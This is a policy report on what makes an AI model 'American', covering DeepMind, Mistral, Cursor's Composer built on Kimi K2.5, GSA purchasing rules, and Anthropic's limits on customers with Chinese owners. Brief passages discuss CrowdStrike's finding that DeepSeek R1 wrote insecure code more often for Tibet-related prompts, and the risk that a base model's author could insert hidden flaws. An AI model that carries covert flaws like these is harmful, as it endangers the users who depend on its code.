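Britain still regulates how DeepMind operates there through its laws on employment, tax and personal data. Since January 2022, the National Security and Investment Act has also let ministers block or reverse deals that threaten national security, including some sales of technology. The act does not cover deals completed before 12 November 2020, so ministers cannot use it to undo Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. They could probably review a sale of the London business to another foreign buyer. But if Google gradually started new projects in California instead of London, there might be no deal to review.

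Britain has little say over the models themselves. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety commitment when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company denied the accusation. Because the commitment was voluntary, the parliamentarians could not enforce it.

The US government could disrupt the London laboratory much more quickly. If Commerce required a licence before any foreign person could use a new Gemini model, as it did with Anthropic's models, many of the London researchers could lose access to a model they helped build.

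### Mistral in France

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is Europe's best-known independent developer of large language models. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, became its largest shareholder by investing €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of the company. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives the military access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. The French government can block foreign takeovers of AI companies, so an American company would need its consent to buy Mistral.

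Mistral depends on the United States most for chips. In June 2025 it announced a data centre near Paris with 18,000 of what were then Nvidia's most advanced chips. ASML cannot supply a substitute because it makes chipmaking machines, not chips. It also relies on American parts and makes light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego.

Mistral's dependence on American cloud companies is more a matter of choice. Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer its models to their customers, which exposes data on those services to American legal demands. But customers can also run many of the models on their own computers. American investors, including Nvidia and the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed, have supplied some of Mistral's funding. They cannot take back what they have invested, though Mistral will need more money. Its September 2025 funding round raised €1.7 billion,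 far less than Anthropic's $131 billion.

If Washington stopped all further supplies, Mistral would probably fall behind over the next few years as its competitors bought better chips, but it and the French military could keep using the models and chips they already had. Anthropic lacked that protection in June 2026. Mistral has it because it developed in France, and an American company could not get it just by registering there.

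### Whether the threat to leave restrains governments

A company can benefit from being able to leave even if it stays. After a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's Tesla pay package in January 2024, Musk moved the registrations of Tesla and SpaceX to Texas. Reports followed that Meta and other companies might also leave Delaware, which depends heavily on incorporation fees. In March 2025 the state changed its law to make it harder for shareholders to sue over deals involving controlling owners. Countries similarly compete for laboratories and data centres, as Britain did for Anthropic.

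But moving a registration from Delaware to Texas is cheap, and the staff can stay where they are. Threats to leave a large market are harder to believe. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI law, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Leaving the United States would cost an American developer much more than leaving Europe would have cost OpenAI. There appears to be no public report that Anthropic threatened to move during either of its disputes with the government, although it had more reason to than any of its competitors.

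A company's size does not necessarily make its threat to leave stronger. Losing a leading developer would do great damage to the United States, which might persuade officials to compromise but would also give them a strong reason to stop the company. They could do so with an export letter or a CFIUS review long before it had moved its people and computers. A threat to move a whole company of Anthropic's size is therefore probably empty, but a threat to start new projects abroad is more credible.

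Customers can also restrain the government by leaving. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that foreign customers might turn to developers in their own countries after the June order, though he thought Europe had no real alternative. Researchers can leave even more easily. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, left the company at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has its headquarters in Paris, and he needed no export licence to take his knowledge with him.

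## What makes a model American

A developer that moved its parent company to London would become British on paper, even if its researchers, chips and most of its customers stayed in the United States. It would be harder to say what its models had become. Federal purchasing rules favour American AI, an executive order promotes its export, and Anthropic turns away customers with Chinese owners, so a good deal of business depends on where people draw the line. A model might count as American because:

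- a company registered in the United States made it;
- Americans own that company;
- the company trained the model in the United States;
- the company used American components, such as the base model, the data and the chips; or
- the company answers to the American government, which can stop it or compel it.

A company's place of registration is the easiest of these criteria to check but the least useful for judging control. Anthropic, for example, is a Delaware corporation, but the Pentagon still designated it a supply chain risk.

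### Cursor's Composer, part by part

In March 2026, Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the popular code editor Cursor, released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits code, without saying where the model came from. Users soon spotted references to Kimi, and the company confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" (Dataconomy, 2026).

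Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the Kimi base. Composer 2.5, released in May, starts from the same version of Kimi, but Cursor's own training accounts for 85 percent of the total, according to handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*. If both figures are right, Cursor went from using three times as much computing power as Moonshot to almost six times as much. These figures are a poor guide to each company's influence on the model, because Cursor was improving a model that could already program, and more training does not remove the base.

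Both companies supplied training data. Moonshot has not published what it trained Kimi on. Cursor added a large body of text, mostly code, then trained the model in simulated sessions with the same tools its customers use. Both companies used American-designed chips. Cursor used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Moonshot has said it trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market. A Taiwanese company manufactures both chips.

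Cursor's investors are mostly American. The venture capital firms Accel and Coatue led its November 2025 funding round, which also included Nvidia and Google. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Cursor accessed Kimi through servers run by Fireworks AI, a Californian company. Moonshot said this was under an "authorized commercial partnership" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Cursor's training ran across several regions, so some of it may have taken place outside the United States.

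| Meaning of "American" | Composer 2.5 | Unmodified Kimi K2.5 on a server in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Registered in the US | Yes | No |
| Owned by Americans | Mostly, judging by its announced investors | No; Moonshot's founder holds a majority of its Beijing company |
| Trained in the US | In part | Apparently not |
| American components | Chips yes, base model no | Chips yes, base model no |
| Answers to the US government | Yes | The server's operator does; Moonshot does not |

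Cursor had commercial reasons for this choice. It competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, as The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out, so it wanted its own model. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, calculated that leading American open models were on average eight months old at the time, while leading Chinese ones were seven weeks old. Cursor has since begun training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware, so later versions of Composer may not need a Chinese base.

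### What open weights change

Because Moonshot published Kimi's weights, anyone can copy, run and retrain them. Moonshot cannot see what users type into a copy on someone else's server or switch that copy off, so Chinese officials can't do either through Moonshot. If intelligence officers demanded data on Composer's customers, Moonshot would presumably have none to give. Moonshot does, however, receive the messages people send through its own app.

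Beijing could still forbid Moonshot to publish its next model, which would leave companies like Cursor building on an ageing one. Moonshot also keeps any rights its licence gives it. The licence requires any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi name prominently, and Cursor was earning far more than that. Robinson said Cursor complied through its arrangement with Fireworks, and Moonshot did not object. If it had objected, it would probably have needed an American court to enforce its terms.

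American developers lose control of their models in the same way once they publish them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military intelligence work. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to stop the researchers.

The weights still carry the effects of the original training, including the political refusals found in Chinese models. Other effects may be harder to notice. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 percent of ordinary cases. The figure rose to 27 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location had nothing to do with the programming task. CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, so filters on DeepSeek's website could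 not have caused the difference. It thought the flaws might be an accidental result of political training and did not conclude that anyone had planted them.

This matters more for a coding tool than a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square would. No one appears to have published a test for the same effect in Kimi K2.5 or Composer, and Cursor's extra training might have weakened it or left it unchanged.

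### The federal purchasing clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the federal government use. It published a draft clause for AI contracts in early March 2026, shortly after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". It allowed contractors to use only those systems and banned any AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

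The ban would have excluded Composer because of Kimi. Read literally, it might also have excluded Gemini, because a British subsidiary helps develop it, and any model that runs on chips made in Taiwan. GSA presumably did not intend to stop the government from buying Google's models. But the draft combined two meanings of "American", where a product is developed and where its parts come from, and few leading products would clearly satisfy both.

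Industry objected immediately. The contractors' coalition CGP (2026) opposed the ban on foreign components, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in its *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* (2026) that competition would fall and the government's costs would rise. According to Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), the ban covered even open-source data and research.

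In June, GSA replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of models that meet three criteria, listed in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The model must be developed, managed and run by a company incorporated in the United States and subject to US law. Foreign governments must not be able to compel disclosure of government data or of details that would compromise the model's security. Incidental foreign components, such as open-source software, are acceptable if they bring no security risk or foreign control.

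The second criterion resembles the question French senators asked Microsoft about American law. It also bars companies under the "direction, influence or control" of an adversary government from developing core parts of a model. Kimi is a core part of Composer, so a contractor would have to decide whether Beijing influences Moonshot. "Influence" is a broad term, and a company that is 18.1 percent state-owned and whose regulator has sent officials to its offices would struggle to show that the government does not influence it.

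PSC (2026), a contractors' group, welcomed the revised draft's risk-based screening of foreign owners but thought its duties on open-weight developers unworkable. Nvidia argued that developers who publish their weights never handle government data and could not meet obligations written for companies that do. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. The Nvidia and Palantir comments are in Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

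GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", which lets an agency change its purchasing rules before it completes formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA has not said when formal rulemaking will begin. The clause covers AI that the government buys, but generally not tools that a contractor uses only internally.

The final text distinguishes fully open models, which have public training data and code as well as public weights, from open-weight models. Contractors do not have to pass the terms on origin and foreign control down to the makers of fully open models, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This exemption does not cover open-weight models, which include Kimi and nearly all of the strongest published models, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new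 contracts*.

It is unclear how much this matters for a product like Composer. Under the final clause, contractors pass obligations only to subcontractors that handle government data, and Moonshot would handle none, but the contractor would still have to account for the model's origin.

The March and June drafts also made suppliers more answerable to the government. Both barred models from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but did not require the supplier to retrain them. The March version gave agencies a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", close to the term Anthropic had just refused. GSA narrowed the licence in June. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic in October, giving agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude. The Pentagon was still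 excluding the company at the time.

### Exports and political neutrality

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack". The order required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete export packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. The government would help the chosen groups with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

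The order does not define "American". It requires applicants to describe whether and to what extent they make their hardware in the United States. A package of Nvidia chips made in Taiwan could therefore qualify if the applicants explained where the chips came from. The aim is to keep other countries from depending on AI from America's adversaries, and for that it matters more who can cut off the supply than where the hardware is made.

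A second order that day told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers should not build into a model's answers. In December, the White House budget office issued guidance on what suppliers must document and disclose, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

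GSA's March draft included the order's "unbiased AI principles", with their reference to diversity. A contractor that broke them could lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. GSA dropped the diversity reference in June and most of the principles in September. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Agencies can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

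Critics of the earlier drafts were relieved but still had doubts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared that officials could call whatever they disliked "ideological" and refuse to work with its maker. Both spoke to Will for *‘Hallelujah’* (2026).

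China's content rules are far broader than the American neutrality order because they apply to every chatbot offered to the public. An American company can ignore the order if it gives up federal sales, but a developer that wants those sales might find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate government version. Private customers would then also get a model shaped by the government's idea of neutrality. No good public evidence shows how often this has happened.

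### Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership

Anthropic had long refused to sell in China, but Chinese companies could buy Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 5 September 2025 Anthropic closed this route with new terms that barred organisations controlled by owners in countries it does not serve, wherever the organisations operate. The ban covered any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

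Anthropic gave several reasons. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic argued that a foreign office or a well-meaning manager does not protect them. Such companies could also use Claude to build products for adversaries' militaries, or train their own models on Claude's answers and compete with American companies. The last reason is commercial as well as strategic, since Anthropic is one of the companies they would compete with.

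An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce the company's revenue by low hundreds of millions of dollars. ByteDance's coding tool Trae, which operates from Singapore, stopped offering Claude that November.

Critics say the rule judges customers by their owners and ignores their conduct. A Singapore company with disqualifying owners loses access even if it stores its data locally and has never dealt with the Chinese military. Yao Shunyu, a researcher from China, wrote that he left Anthropic for Google DeepMind partly because he strongly disagreed with Anthropic's statements about China. Critics also say the rule sends customers to Chinese developers such as Zhipu, which immediately offered Claude users free credit to switch to its models.

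The 50 percent test is also a poor measure of control, since a founder can control a company with a minority of its shares, as MiniMax's founder does. The test counts shares held by companies headquartered in China, so a Singapore company owned by Chinese citizens, such as the hypothetical Osier, might pass it. Anthropic could still refuse Osier under the broader wording on control, but it would then have to judge each case.

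The rule also failed to keep out determined companies, judging by Anthropic's accusations of distillation a year later. It probably did more to stop companies that obey contracts.

### Gulf shareholders in American AI companies

Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among the investors in a $13 billion funding round three days before it announced the rule. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. MGX's chairman is the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser and a brother of the country's president.

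Gulf investment is common in the industry. MGX has invested in OpenAI since 2024 and owns part of TikTok's American joint venture. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI. Its xAI shares became SpaceX shares when the two companies merged, so if SpaceX bought Cursor, Humain would own a small part of Composer too.

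Most of these stakes are hard to measure because funding announcements usually list the investors but not how much each one bought. An early exception came from the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where court filings in March 2024 showed that an Abu Dhabi state-owned investor was buying about $500 million of FTX's shares in Anthropic. Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

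Dario Amodei defended taking Gulf money in a July 2025 memo to staff, which Wired published. He admitted that taking it would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He wanted the investors to have a purely financial stake, with no say in how Anthropic operates.

Critics see a double standard because Anthropic refuses customers owned by Chinese companies but lets authoritarian governments own part of Anthropic. The cases differ in that a customer can use the model, which is what Anthropic says it fears, while a minority shareholder gets a share of the profits. The governments' funds also cannot outvote Anthropic's founders on most matters once the founders have their special share.

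But investors can gain influence without votes. Anthropic will need more capital to pay for computing power, so its executives may consider the wishes of a fund that could invest in the next round, even if that fund has no board seat. There is no public evidence that a Gulf investor has changed a decision about an American model. If foreign ownership makes a company less American, though, Gulf stakes should count the same way Chinese ones do.

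### A national label or separate disclosures

The best argument for keeping the label is that it's simple. A purchasing officer in a small agency cannot investigate a model's training data or trace its developer's investors through several funds. Officials can check where a company is registered in minutes, and if something goes wrong, they can sue, fine or question an American company. A ministry in another country choosing between American and Chinese AI may likewise mostly want to know which government could cut it off.

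The label also covers risks that no test can rule out. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews told GSA, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This makes sense for preventing data leaks, but less sense for preventing hidden flaws, which a model's author could insert without ever seeing a customer's data. GSA had this risk in mind when it asked the public about changes that could covertly affect a model's outputs without a change of contractor.

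One argument against giving a model a single nationality is that different parties have different kinds of power over it. Whoever runs the servers can read the data, and whoever trained the base model could have hidden something in it. Chip suppliers and cloud companies can cut off the service, and shareholders may influence what the company does next. For Composer, these companies are in at least two countries. Calling it American would hide its Chinese base model, while calling it Chinese would wrongly suggest that Beijing can read its users' code.

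Separate disclosures would let buyers weigh the risks that matter to them. Composer's buyers would learn that its base model is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, that Cursor did the later training, that Fireworks is a host, and in which countries users' data is processed. They would also learn of any state shareholders and any government content rules that affected the training. A city council buying a coding assistant might accept all this, while an intelligence agency might reject Composer because of its base model alone.

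Officials already use parts of this approach. The export order requires a description of where hardware comes from. GSA's March draft would have made contractors name every AI system they used and say whether anyone had modified it to comply with foreign rules.

Disclosures work only if they are true and someone reads them. Companies would probably disagree about how far back to trace a model, especially when one developer has trained on the outputs of another's model. A disclosure rule would also need penalties, since Cursor named its base model only after users had identified it. For the most sensitive work, a government may reasonably refuse any supplier that a rival state can compel, even if that supplier discloses everything.
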